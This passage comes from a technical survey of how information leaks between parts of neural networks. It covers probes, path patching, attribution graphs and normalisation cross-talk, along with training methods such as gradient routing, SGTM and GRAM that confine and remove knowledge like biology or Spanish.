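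Critics object to leakage for three main reasons. First, a user who corrects a concept may unknowingly overwrite hidden information, with unpredictable results. Second, the list of concepts no longer fully explains the answer. Third, the hidden information may include accidental patterns in the training data that don't hold in other data.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that the named concepts are rarely enough to determine the answer. In one experiment, models had to identify 200 bird species after learning only 22 of the dataset's 112 concepts. A model designed to prevent leakage was right 47.6 per cent of the time. A model with 500 extra unnamed activations was right 73.3 per cent of the time and predicted the named concepts almost as well. Its accuracy also improved when someone corrected its concept predictions.

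Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage *benign* if the additional information makes up for the missing concepts and each named concept has its own component that a user can change without disturbing the rest. Models do not always meet these conditions. Some leaky models hardly responded to corrections until their training penalized wrong answers made when the correct concepts were supplied.

To test the second argument, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five activations with the largest weights for each species in the two models. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, about as many as for two leak-free models with different random seeds (4.5). This is good evidence that the leaky model still relies on the same main concepts. The comparison doesn't measure the combined contribution of the 500 unnamed activations, and the gain of almost 26 percentage points suggests they contribute a lot. Espinosa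 Zarlenga does not try to refute the third argument, and accepts that it raises legitimate concerns.

Whether the defence succeeds depends on the claim about the model. Benign leakage is compatible with the claim that correcting a concept changes the answer sensibly, but it refutes the claim that only the named concepts affect the answer.

### What a failed search for leaks can rule out

A probe that succeeds on new data proves that the information is there. One that fails shows only that this reader, with this much training data, did not find it. Xu and colleagues give a formula for how far an estimate of usable information can be from the truth. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the error is at most

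4R + 2B√(2 ln(1/δ)/N),

where N is the number of examples, B limits how extreme the readers' log-probabilities can be, and R measures how easily the family of readers can fit random noise.

Suppose every reader gives each answer a probability of at least 1 per cent, so B is about 4.6. With 10,000 examples and 95 per cent confidence, the second term alone is 0.25 nats. A leak of that size could let a reader answer an evenly split yes-or-no question correctly about 84 per cent of the time. With a million examples, the term falls to 0.025 nats. A richer family of readers can detect more kinds of leak, but it increases R, so it needs more data for an equally tight limit.

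This is a worst-case guarantee, and probes usually do better. Planted signals give a more practical limit. If a probe reliably finds a planted signal that raises accuracy by two percentage points, it would probably also find a real leak of the same strength and form. It could still miss a leak with a different form, such as one that depends on a combination of neurons.

In the two-digit network, a probe on the right half can identify the left digit 25 per cent of the time without any leak. A researcher might report that a linear probe and a small MLP, each trained on 50,000 digit pairs, scored no more than 26 per cent on 10,000 new pairs, and that both detected a planted signal that raised accuracy by two percentage points. That would be good evidence against a leak that either kind of probe can detect on such pairs. A stronger probe or a different set of digits might still reveal one.

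## Tracing the paths that cross a boundary

Probes and ablation can reveal a leak from part A to part B, but not the route it takes. The signal may go directly from A to B, pass through a third part, or pass through components that all parts share. An engineer needs to know the route to stop the leak, because cutting the direct connection achieves little if most of the signal takes an indirect route.

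### Changing one path at a time

Ablating a unit changes the input of everything that reads from it. *Path patching* changes the signal on one route only. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) introduced it in a study of how GPT-2 small picks the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John. Suppose a researcher wants to know how one attention head, the sender, directly affects a later one, the receiver. The method needs two prompts that differ in the relevant respect, and takes three steps:

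1. Run the model on both prompts and record the output of every head.
2. Run the first prompt again, but give the sender its output from the second prompt and hold all other heads at their original outputs. Record what the receiver would now compute.
3. Run the first prompt once more, give the receiver this new activity, let everything after it respond, and measure the change in the answer.

Holding the other heads fixed in step 2 blocks every route through a third head. But the MLPs still respond, so a signal that reaches the receiver through an MLP counts as direct. If that MLP belongs to a different part, the researcher has to hold it fixed too.

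Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. They rewrite the network so that each path has its own copy of the input. For two layers, f₀ and f₁, that share a residual stream, this gives

output = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀.

In a normal run, all four copies are equal. Suppose f₀ doubles its input, f₁ squares its input, and x is 1, so the output is 9 + 2 + 1 = 12. Setting only x₃ to 0 lowers the output to 4, so the path from f₀ into f₁ accounts for 8. Setting both x₃ and x₁ to 0, which removes all of f₀'s effect, lowers the output to 2. Ablating f₀ would therefore show a total loss of 10, but not that 8 of it comes from the path through f₁.

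The number of paths doubles with every layer, so researchers usually test groups of them. They name the paths they think matter, feed a different input to all the others, and measure how much of the behaviour remains. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried this on a small transformer with two attention layers of eight heads each. Two of its heads perform *induction*, which means that if a text has already contained "Nathan", they predict "athan" the next time the token "N" appears. A claim about which paths matter scores 0 per cent if it does no better than assuming that these heads have no effect, and 100 per cent if it reproduces the model's error on every example.

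A head's *query* helps determine which earlier tokens it attends to. An initial claim that the query depends only on the current token, read directly from the residual stream, scored 48.7 per cent. Adding eight paths, each carrying the same token through one first-layer head, raised the score to 72.6 per cent. The average gain was only about three points per path, so someone testing the paths one at a time might have dismissed all eight. Omissions also add up across claims. The initial claims about the two heads' queries, keys and values scored 48.7, 53.3 and 64.1 per cent separately, but only 28.2 per cent together.

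A path between two heads may also carry several unrelated signals. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that heads, like neurons, often have more than one role. Following a single signal therefore requires units smaller than heads.

### How an attribution graph works

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trace paths between learned features. They draw an *attribution graph*, which maps the features active on one prompt and their influences on one another and on the answer. The method has six steps:

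1. **Replace the MLPs.** The researchers train a *cross-layer transcoder*, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to reproduce what the MLPs compute. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.
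2. **Add the errors back.** The features reproduce Haiku's MLP outputs with an average error of about 22 per cent. For the prompt under study, the researchers add the missing remainder at each layer and token as an *error node*, so that the output matches the original model exactly.
3. **Freeze attention and normalisation.** They hold two things at their values from the original run: how much each token attends to every earlier one, and the number by which normalisation divides the stream. Each feature's input is then a simple sum of contributions from earlier nodes.
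4. **Draw the edges.** The edge from source s to target t has strength A = a × w. Here a is the activation of s, and w adds up every route from what s writes to what t reads, through the residual stream and the frozen heads.
5. **Prune.** The researchers ignore the signs of the edges, scale each node's incoming edges to add up to 1, and sum the strength of all routes to the answer, however many steps they take. They keep the most influential nodes until these account for about 80 per cent of the total influence, then keep the edges that account for about 98 per cent of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500.
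6. **Test.** They group similar features by hand, change a group's activity in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

Training the transcoder takes the most computation. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 3,844 hours on one H100 chip for a model with 9 billion parameters.

### From French to shared features and back

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to English, French and Chinese versions of a sentence asking for the opposite of "small". A natural boundary here would separate features that belong to one language from features that deal with meaning in any language.

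In the French graph, the word "contraire" activates shared features for opposites and "petit" activates those for smallness. Other shared features then promote words for "large". The opening quotation mark and other cues activate features that track the language, and these lead to features that produce the French word. The signal therefore crosses the boundary twice, from French into the shared part and back out.

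No model could answer in French without these crossings, so they are not leaks. A leak would be a bias toward one language inside the shared part, and Lindsey and colleagues found such a bias. The shared features for "large" often have stronger direct effects on English words than on French or Chinese ones. English seems to be the default, so the shared part is only approximately neutral.

Pruning makes the three languages appear to share fewer features. Of the 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. Comparing only the pruned graphs would put the overlap at 37 per cent instead of 74.

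To test the shared part, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for opposites and switched on synonym features they had found with an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym in the right language each time. But they had to set the synonym features to six times their natural activation, which pushed the model well outside its normal range.

The graph also lacks the task's central step, from "opposite" and "small" to "large". The features for opposites appear to act by changing where attention heads look. The method freezes attention, so it can't draw an edge for this effect, and Lindsey and colleagues call the case a kind of counterexample to their approach.

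### How much a graph captures

Ameisen and colleagues score graphs in two ways. *Completeness* is the share of the nodes' input that comes from features or tokens instead of error nodes, weighted by each node's influence on the answer. *Replacement* is the share of the influence on the answer that traces back to the prompt's tokens. It is the stricter score because influence can't be traced back past an error node.

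One scored graph traces how an 18-layer research model completes "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". The graph has a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, so 39 per cent of the influence starts at error nodes. A leak that passes through an error node seems to begin there, and the graph doesn't show which part it came from. When Haiku refused a disguised request for malware, almost all the nodes on the disguised text were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal.

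Separate transcoders for each layer gave a replacement score of only 0.37 on the telephone prompt. The cross-layer version does better partly because it shortens the paths, which can leave out crossings. When the smaller model completes "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the layer-by-layer graph shows features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other in turn, but the cross-layer graph doesn't. If those features belonged to different parts, the cross-layer graph would omit repeated crossings of the boundary.

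The graph also omits suppressed features, since it includes only active ones. If part A affects part B by keeping a feature inactive, the graph won't show that effect unless the researcher adds the feature by hand.

The edges that do appear are informative but imperfect. Across 20 prompts, the graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first feature. Predictions of a change's effects were reasonably good one layer later and much worse many layers later. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

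Improvements since then have been modest. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) divides a budget of active features among the layers according to the input. Its graphs averaged 0.617 for replacement and 0.902 for completeness over 100 prompts. At the same budget of 360 features per token, its per-layer counterpart scored 0.04 lower on replacement and 0.008 lower on completeness. These averages are not directly comparable with the scores for the telephone graph, which are for a single prompt.

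*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces the concept that a probe detects, which suits a leak that a probe has just found. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies attribution graphs to image generators that process text and image in separate streams. Influence shifts from the text stream to the image stream as the picture forms, though in one model this shift was only half complete at a late stage. Both *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) still treat attention and normalisation as constants, so the frozen steps remain a problem.

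### Channels that every part shares

Two parts can influence each other even if no feature in one writes a direction that the other reads. The residual stream is the most obvious shared channel. Attention and normalisation are less obvious because they let one part change the strength of another part's signal.

Each attention head divides a fixed amount of attention among the tokens. If token t has score wₜ, its share is e^(wₜ) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens. Suppose there are only two tokens and their scores are equal, so each gets half. If part B raises the first token's score by 2, the second token's share falls to about 12 per cent. Any information that part A uses from the second token then arrives at about a quarter of its former strength, even though B did not change that token's score.

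Normalisation, which accounts for some self-repair, has a similar effect inside a single token's stream, because the model applies it before each layer reads the stream as well as before computing the final scores. Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024), in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*, show what this does to parts that occupy separate subspaces. If the stream is x = x_A + x_B, a layer that reads only A's subspace receives

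x_A / |x_A + x_B|.

Part B's signal still contributes to the denominator in the normalisation. Suppose A's and B's signals are perpendicular, with lengths 12 and 9. The stream then has length 15, and the layer receives A's signal at 12/15 = 0.8. If B's signal grows to 16, the stream's length becomes 20 and A's signal drops to 0.6, a loss of a quarter. Everything else in the stream that did not grow shrinks by the same proportion. A probe on A's subspace before normalisation would detect no change.

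Menary and colleagues prove that attention can read such subspaces independently only if the subspaces are perpendicular and each signal keeps a constant length. Otherwise, a change in one part rescales the attention scores that depend on another, and a head may switch to a different token. They call this switch *circuit collapse*. In models trained to add numbers, it happened about 1 per cent of the time when they artificially changed vector lengths by up to 10 per cent. They expect a fully trained model to manage the interference on familiar inputs, so the risk is mainly on unfamiliar ones.

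Attribution graphs omit this influence because they freeze the divisor. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is one reason their graphs give the wrong size for some effects. To measure the influence, a researcher can intervene on part A twice, first with the divisor free to change and then with it held at its original value. The difference between the two effects on B is due to normalisation. Repeating the comparison with attention patterns, first free and then held fixed, shows how much of the effect depends on changes in those patterns.

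### Many faint overlaps

Superposition causes cross-talk that has no main route. Two random directions in a space of d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, which is 1/64, or 0.016, in 4,096 dimensions. A layer that reads one feature therefore picks up about 1.6 per cent of any other active feature. If k other features are active at strength 1 with random signs, their contributions partly cancel, and the total interference is typically

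√(k/d).

With 100 other features, this is 10/64, or about 0.16. Cutting the strongest of the 100 connections would typically lower it only to about 0.15. But if all the contributions had the same sign, they would add up to about 1.25, more than the signal from a real feature at strength 1.

A threshold can remove most of this noise. If a reader ignores anything below 0.5, each inactive feature has roughly a 1 in 1,500 chance of passing by accident. With a million features, that still means about 700 false signals per token. A higher threshold would remove more of them, but also weak signals that are real.

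How the errors accumulate depends on what later layers do with them. If ten layers each pass on what they receive and add an error of 0.16, the total grows with the square root of the number of layers when the errors are independent, reaching about 0.5. When the errors all point the same way, the total grows in proportion to the number of layers, reaching about 1.6. Thresholds between the layers would stop most of this growth, but an error large enough to pass a threshold would continue as if it were a real signal.

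These figures assume random directions. Training can do better by giving features that often occur together directions that hardly overlap, and leaving large overlaps between features that rarely do. Ameisen and colleagues found signs of this in their 18-layer model, as Turner and colleagues did in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Even among the strongest one in a million connections, many linked features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens.

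### How pruning hides a leak

Suppose 400 edges run from part A to part B, each carrying 0.1 per cent of the total effect on B, and six edges inside B carry 10 per cent each. If the effects of the 400 edges all have the same sign, A supplies 40 per cent of the total. Removing every edge below 1 per cent deletes all 400 and makes B look completely isolated from A. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* uses a fixed cut-off of this kind.

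A less drastic rule keeps the strongest edges until they reach a set share of the total. At 80 per cent, it would keep the six large edges and 200 of the small ones. A's apparent share would be 20/80, or 25 per cent, still well below 40 per cent.

Ameisen and colleagues pruned one graph at four levels, for a prompt that the model completes with the end of an acronym:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
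|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Reducing the number of nodes from 236 to 55 lowers completeness by 17 percentage points, an average of less than 0.1 points for each node removed. The edges in the example make similarly small contributions.

The remedy is to add up the crossing edges before pruning. The researcher first assigns every feature to a part, without looking at the edges. For each feature t in part B, the input from part A is then

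c(t) = the sum of A(s→t) over all features s in part A.

A feature's incoming edges add up to its total input, so dividing c(t) by that total gives the share that comes from A. The graph can be pruned after this calculation, as long as the drawing keeps one edge for c(t). Repeating the calculation with features randomly assigned to parts, layer by layer, shows how much crossing to expect from an arbitrary boundary.

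The sum is worth reporting both with and without the signs. If the 400 edges had random signs, they would typically add up to only 2 per cent, but their absolute values would still add up to 40 per cent. A small signed sum with a large absolute sum means that the influences cancel on this prompt. They may not cancel on other prompts, so the test needs many of them.

The sum omits any influence that the graph doesn't capture. Error nodes belong to no part, so the results should list their contribution separately, as a leak of unknown origin. The edges also leave out influence through attention patterns and normalisation, which has to be measured with the paired interventions described above. Removing 400 edges together may also push some features below their thresholds, which would make the real effect differ from the sum. Patching the whole bundle in the original model would test this.

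Memory can also be a limit. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) computes edges for only the 7,500 most influential features because larger graphs fit poorly in memory, which is already a form of pruning. A program could avoid this pruning by computing all the edges into one feature of part B, adding them up by part, and discarding them before moving to the next feature. This needs little memory but takes a backward pass for every feature in B.

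### Models with fewer connections to trace

Another approach is to train a model with so few connections that a researcher can list them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a team at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

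The team then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks, holding every unit outside the circuit at its average activation. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model that predicts code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

One of these circuits determines whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects the opening mark, and another indicates which type it is. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string. The circuit has nine edges. Its two neurons and two attention channels have 41 in total, so only 32 connect them to anything outside this task. Someone looking for leaks could check all 32 individually. That would be impractical in an ordinary model,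 where each neuron connects to every dimension of the residual stream.

Sparse weights do not remove the shared channels. In another circuit, with only four edges, an attention head measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Additional text dilutes the average, so the team predicted that the model would fail on long lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability failed in the same way. Text unrelated to the brackets can thus interfere with the count without any extra connection.

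Smaller circuits can also overlap. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* reports that the roles of a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be described individually, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models. But it reports that one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. So although the 16-fold reduction makes crossing paths easier to find, it doesn't show that different tasks use separate weights.

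For a given total number of parameters, making the weights sparser makes the model worse at predicting code. Larger models improve the trade-off between capability and interpretability, but the team could not yet scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights and keep the circuits interpretable. They describe the sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems.

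The team therefore also tried training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary model, with *bridges* that translate activations between the two at every layer. A researcher could then trace a path in the sparse model and test it in the ordinary one. The results are preliminary, and any signal the bridges fail to translate would be as hard to trace as one passing through an error node.

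## Training a boundary into the network and measuring what leaks

The methods so far look for boundaries in networks that weren't trained to have them. The alternative is to choose a boundary before training and control what each part learns. Golechha and colleagues trained for clusterability, which encouraged clusters to form but didn't specify what each one would do. Other methods assign each kind of training data to a part. The researcher then knows where each kind of knowledge should be and can measure how much of it ended up elsewhere.

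### Controlling which weights learn

Training works backwards from the error on each example to compute a gradient, which shows how each weight should change. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) multiplies the gradient on each connection by a factor α that depends on the example. Setting α to 1 everywhere gives ordinary training, and setting it to 0 on a connection stops the example from changing any weights through that connection. The prediction still uses the whole network.

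Cloud and colleagues' simplest demonstration used an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses an image into a short code (here, 32 numbers) and rebuilds the image from it. Images of the digits 0 to 4 could train only the first half of the code, and images of 5 to 9 only the second half. A penalty on large values encouraged the halves to specialise. To look for leaks, they trained a separate decoder to rebuild all ten digits from the second half alone. It rebuilt 5 to 9 well but produced almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4.

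Keeping the other digits' data away from the second half would not have been enough. When Cloud and colleagues trained an ordinary autoencoder on only five of the digits, its code still contained enough information to rebuild the other five.

The separation was less clean in a language model with 0.7 billion parameters. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the prediction error more on general web text (by 1.94) than on texts about hazardous biology (by 1.69). Brief retraining on general text repaired most of the general damage. After further training on two of the biology texts, the remaining increases in error were 0.18 for biology and 0.03 for general text. The neurons held virology knowledge, but the rest of the model also depended on them.

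### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking (SGTM). It reserves a small part of every layer for the domain that an engineer may want to delete. In a model with 64 million parameters, this target part had one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 MLP neurons in each layer. Three rules govern training:

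| Training data | State of the target part during prediction | Weights that the data can change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as target | On | Only the target part |
| Unlabelled | On | All |
| Labelled as something else | Set to zero | All except the target part |

After training, the engineer deletes the target part by setting its weights to zero. The last rule prepares the model for this, because the other weights have already had to work without the target part.

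The original version of gradient routing blocked the error signal as it travelled back through the network. Blocking it distorted what the permitted weights learned and still let target data change some weights outside the target part. SGTM calculates the full gradient first, then discards the changes to weights that the training example should not affect.

Shilov and colleagues tested SGTM on about 1.2 billion tokens of children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target. They deliberately left one gap in the boundary by letting both languages change the tokens' starting vectors, which the engineer does not delete. They did this because many Spanish tokens never occur in English.

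### Measuring leakage in tokens

Perfect labels are unrealistic for large datasets, so Shilov and colleagues hid the labels of some of the Spanish stories. Unlabelled stories can change any weight, so their content can leak into the part that remains after deletion. This is training leakage, and they measured it in four steps:

1. Train ordinary models on all the English stories plus increasing amounts of Spanish, and record each model's error on new Spanish text.
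2. Train a model with SGTM on all the stories, with some of the Spanish labels hidden.
3. Delete the Spanish part and measure the error on the same Spanish text.
4. Work out how many Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need to reach that error, and divide by the number of unlabelled Spanish tokens in the SGTM run.

With 20 per cent of the labels hidden, the SGTM model saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After deletion, it predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so

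leakage = 965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.0067.

Data filtering removes the labelled target data before training. Its leakage is 1 by definition, because the model learns from the unlabelled stories as usual.

A model with a leakage of 0.0067 can have kept more than 0.67 per cent of what it could have learned, because a model learns most from the first examples of a language. If every tenfold increase in Spanish text beyond the first 1,000 tokens reduced the error by the same amount, 965,000 tokens would give about 58 per cent of the improvement that 144 million tokens give. The real curve may be quite different, so reporting the error alongside the leakage ratio is useful.

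The measure may also be biased in either direction. It attributes all the remaining Spanish to the unlabelled stories, although some may have come from labelled ones through the shared starting vectors, which would make leakage look too high. Deletion can also leave Spanish words with extremely low probabilities, which inflates the error and makes leakage look too low. In their main results, Shilov and colleagues corrected for this by adjusting each token's score after training, but they left out the correction when measuring leakage.

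Leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, whatever share of the labels was missing. In the largest model it stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40 per cent of the Spanish unlabelled. Extra space for Spanish does not explain the drop, because the target part had 64 neurons per layer at every size and its share of the neurons fell from 12.5 to about 3 per cent. But the larger models also trained on more text, and even 64 million parameters is tiny for a language model. The trend is encouraging but is weak evidence about models thousands of times larger.

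### Absorption

Unlabelled Spanish text could change any weight, yet removing the Spanish part of the network also removed most of what the network had learned from that text. Cloud and colleagues call this effect *absorption* and propose an explanation. Labelled examples first create useful features in the target part. These features then become active on similar unlabelled examples and help to predict them. Little error remains on those examples, so training does little to build the same features in the rest of the network.

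Absorption can extend beyond the labelled topic. In another model, Cloud and colleagues routed only the token "California" to a single coordinate of the residual stream, but the tokens most closely aligned with that coordinate also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". The explanation also predicts that absorption should fail when unlabelled target text never reaches the target module. This is the case in a design called DEMix, where each layer sends a text through only one module, and Cloud and colleagues found no absorption there.

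Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption in the size of the gradients. They took a trained SGTM model, turned off all the masks and calculated how much each story would change each part, relative to the size of the part's weights. As expected, Spanish stories would mainly change the Spanish part. But English stories would change the other weights only slightly more than Spanish stories would. Little Spanish leaked into those weights according to the leakage measure, although gradient size alone would suggest that a lot did.

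The direction of the changes may explain the discrepancy. A hundred changes of size 1 move a weight by 100 if they all point the same way, but typically by only about 10 if their signs are random. Shilov and colleagues also suspect that direction matters but did not test it. The model they examined had been trained with perfect labels, so its gradients show how a finished model would respond to unlabelled Spanish, not how the Spanish part formed. What remains after deletion is therefore a better measure of training leakage than gradient size, which does not show where knowledge was stored.

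### Removing biology

In a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia, with biology as the target. An automatic classifier labeled the articles, and articles on other subjects could still contain some biology. The team compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed only the biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

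The first three columns below show how much less computation an ordinary model would need to do equally well on each kind of text. A high figure means poor performance, so it is desirable only for biology. The last column shows how many tokens of further training on biology each model needed to match an ordinary model on biology.

| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General topics | Tokens to relearn biology |
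|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% | 92 million |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% | 92 million |

(The negative figures arise because the filtered models spent the computation they saved on general topics.)

SGTM removed slightly more biology knowledge than either filter and harmed related subjects less than the strict filter did. Shilov and colleagues also tested *representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU), which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model by disrupting its activity on the target text. The RMU model relearned the biology after 13 million tokens. The SGTM model needed about seven times as many, which suggests that SGTM had removed the knowledge rather than hiding it. However, when they compared SGTM with filtered models of similar general ability, its error on biology initially fell faster than the weak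 filter's during relearning, so SGTM may have removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

Even before deletion, the SGTM model was poor at biology, matching an ordinary model trained with 85 per cent less computation. The strict boundary had confined biology to one head and 64 neurons per layer, which were not enough to learn the subject well. Some of the apparent success at removing biology may therefore come from the model never having learned it.

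Shilov and colleagues then enlarged the target part to 256 neurons and let training on biology change the starting vectors and the MLPs' output weights. This reduced the penalty on biology before deletion to 30 per cent, but the penalty after deletion also fell, from 99 to 88 per cent. Since a part that has learned nothing also leaks nothing, a leakage test should report performance both before and after deletion.

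### Auxiliary modules

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, wanted a part that worked well when present and left little behind when removed. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds several small MLPs to the ordinary MLP in each layer, one for each sensitive domain. If E₁ is the ordinary MLP, or core, and the other Eᵢ are the modules, the layer's output is

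h_out = Σᵢ mᵢ Eᵢ(h_in),

where mᵢ is 1 if a module is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on. Attention and the tokens' starting vectors also count as core weights.

Text from a sensitive domain runs through the core and that domain's module. It always trains the module, but trains the core only with a set probability. General text trains the core, sometimes with a randomly chosen module switched on, so the core learns to work with or without one.

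Roland and colleagues first tested GRAM on realistic data with an 800-million-parameter model and four domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Each domain had about 40 million tokens, compared with 16 billion tokens of general text. The core learned from half of the batches of specialist text, but Roland and colleagues sampled this text at three or four times its share of the data, so the core received more updates from it than it would in ordinary training. The boundary therefore relies on the modules learning the material first, rather than on keeping specialist data out of the core. This may be another case of absorption, though Roland and colleagues say that this explanation needs direct testing.

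They compared GRAM with models trained on filtered data, scoring each by its *compute ratio*, the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same error. A ratio of 1 means equal performance. In an earlier experiment with children's stories, GRAM averaged 0.95 on topics whose module was on, and the filtered models averaged 0.96. On stories about deadlines, a topic both were meant to lack, GRAM scored 0.61 and the filtered models 0.65. The 800-million-parameter model also matched filtering closely. It could reproduce five filtered models, one with no specialist domain and four with one domain each, using a fifth of their combined training compute.

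A simpler method did about as well in that experiment. It trains the core without specialist text, freezes it, and then trains a small set of extra weights, called a *LoRA adapter*, for each domain. GRAM did better when labels were missing. With half the training data unlabelled, its compute ratio on domains it was supposed to lack was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. Those two methods had to treat unlabelled specialist text as general text, but GRAM ran it through all the modules, so the matching module could learn from it. Roland and colleagues removed the labels at random, whereas a real classifier would probably miss particular kinds of text. They list such errors among the questions still to study.

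Models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters all closely matched the results of filtering. Larger models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on the missing domains, and fine-tuning on those domains closed less of the gap. But the fine-tuning always used about half a million tokens, which was a smaller share of the training data for larger models, so the apparent gain in robustness may partly reflect a weaker test. Roland and colleagues also caution that larger models still performed better on the missing domains than smaller ones did.

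Roland and colleagues did only one run at each size from 2 billion parameters up. At 5 billion, GRAM's score for the domain it kept was out of line with the trend, which they attribute to their settings. They have not tested how later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, affects the boundary, and nobody has applied the method to Anthropic's production models. The three papers are also not fully independent, because Alex Cloud co-wrote all of them.

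### Planting knowledge to test the search for it

A boundary imposed in training can also be used to test methods for locating knowledge in a network. Without a known answer, researchers can only check whether one method agrees with another, and both may be wrong. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) created a known answer by putting personal details of invented people in chosen weights of two language models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters.

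The researchers divided 1,200 profiles into six groups and gave each group its own randomly chosen 5 per cent of the eligible weights. Text about a person could change only the weights of that person's group, while ordinary text could change all the weights. After training, three of the groups contained details to remove and the other three details to keep.

Boglioni and colleagues then applied several unlearning methods and checked which weights had changed. They scored each method by AUC, here the chance that a weight from the right set ranks above a weight from outside it. They tried several ways of ranking the weights and used the one that gave each method its highest score. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best practical method scored 0.515, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing, even though it had stopped the model from giving most of the addresses. The change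 in output therefore didn't show that the method had found where the model stored them.

A simple method that was given the right weights to edit scored 0.915. That score is high by construction, because the method could change nothing else, but testing whether the removed details could be recovered is informative. Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned each model further on other people's details, then prompted it for the removed addresses up to 200 times per person. The model edited in the right weights revealed the fewest addresses, but the best practical method was equally resistant for phone numbers and driving licences.

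The planted weights are scattered at random, and ordinary training may store facts in more regular patterns that are easier to find. Two of the methods could edit only certain components, but they did no better when Boglioni and colleagues scored them only within those components. The test also scores a method by which weights it changes, so a method could score poorly if it suppresses a fact by changing the weights that read it instead of those that store it. A poor score is strong evidence against a claim that a method removes knowledge at its source, but weaker evidence against other uses of the method.

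### Encouraging specialisation without forbidding leakage

Other methods encourage parts to specialise without trying to keep knowledge out of the rest of the network. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) trained a mixture-of-experts model with 14 billion parameters and 128 experts per layer. Each token in a standard model can use any expert, but EMO restricts all the tokens in a document to the same pool of experts, which can differ between documents. Texts on similar subjects come to share experts, although nobody labels the subjects.

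This worked well for running a small part of the model. When Wang and colleagues kept only the quarter of the experts most relevant to a subject, accuracy fell by about 1 percentage point, compared with about 10 points in a standard model. When they kept an eighth, it fell by about 3 points, compared with about 15 in the standard model. The experts also grouped by topics such as health and politics, while those in the standard model grouped by features such as prepositions.

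These tests show that the chosen experts are nearly sufficient, but not that they are necessary, since other experts might hold copies of the same knowledge. Wang and colleagues suggest that engineers could switch off experts for risky subjects instead of filtering the training data. To support this, they would have to remove the experts for one subject, measure what the remaining experts can still do, and compare the result with a model trained without that subject. EMO's training doesn't prevent a medical text from using experts that also handle other subjects, and one expert and all the attention weights are always on.

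*CORTEX* (Meng, Tang and Wong, 2026) instead divides the weights of an ordinary dense model into small groups, such as those of one attention head. Each group belongs partly to a shared module and partly to modules for particular domains, with shares that add up to 1. During training, the method compares the gradients from different domains. If they point in similar directions, the group's share in the shared module grows. If one domain produces a large gradient that differs from the others, that domain's share grows. Data from a domain then changes a group in proportion to the group's shares in the shared module and in that domain's module.

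To test the modules, Meng and colleagues subtracted each module's share of the weights and measured the increase in prediction error:

| Model | Module's own domain | Other domains (average) | Own domain, random shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million parameters | 0.190 | 0.006 | 0.010 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.156 | 0.011 | 0.037 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.166 | 0.006 | 0.030 |

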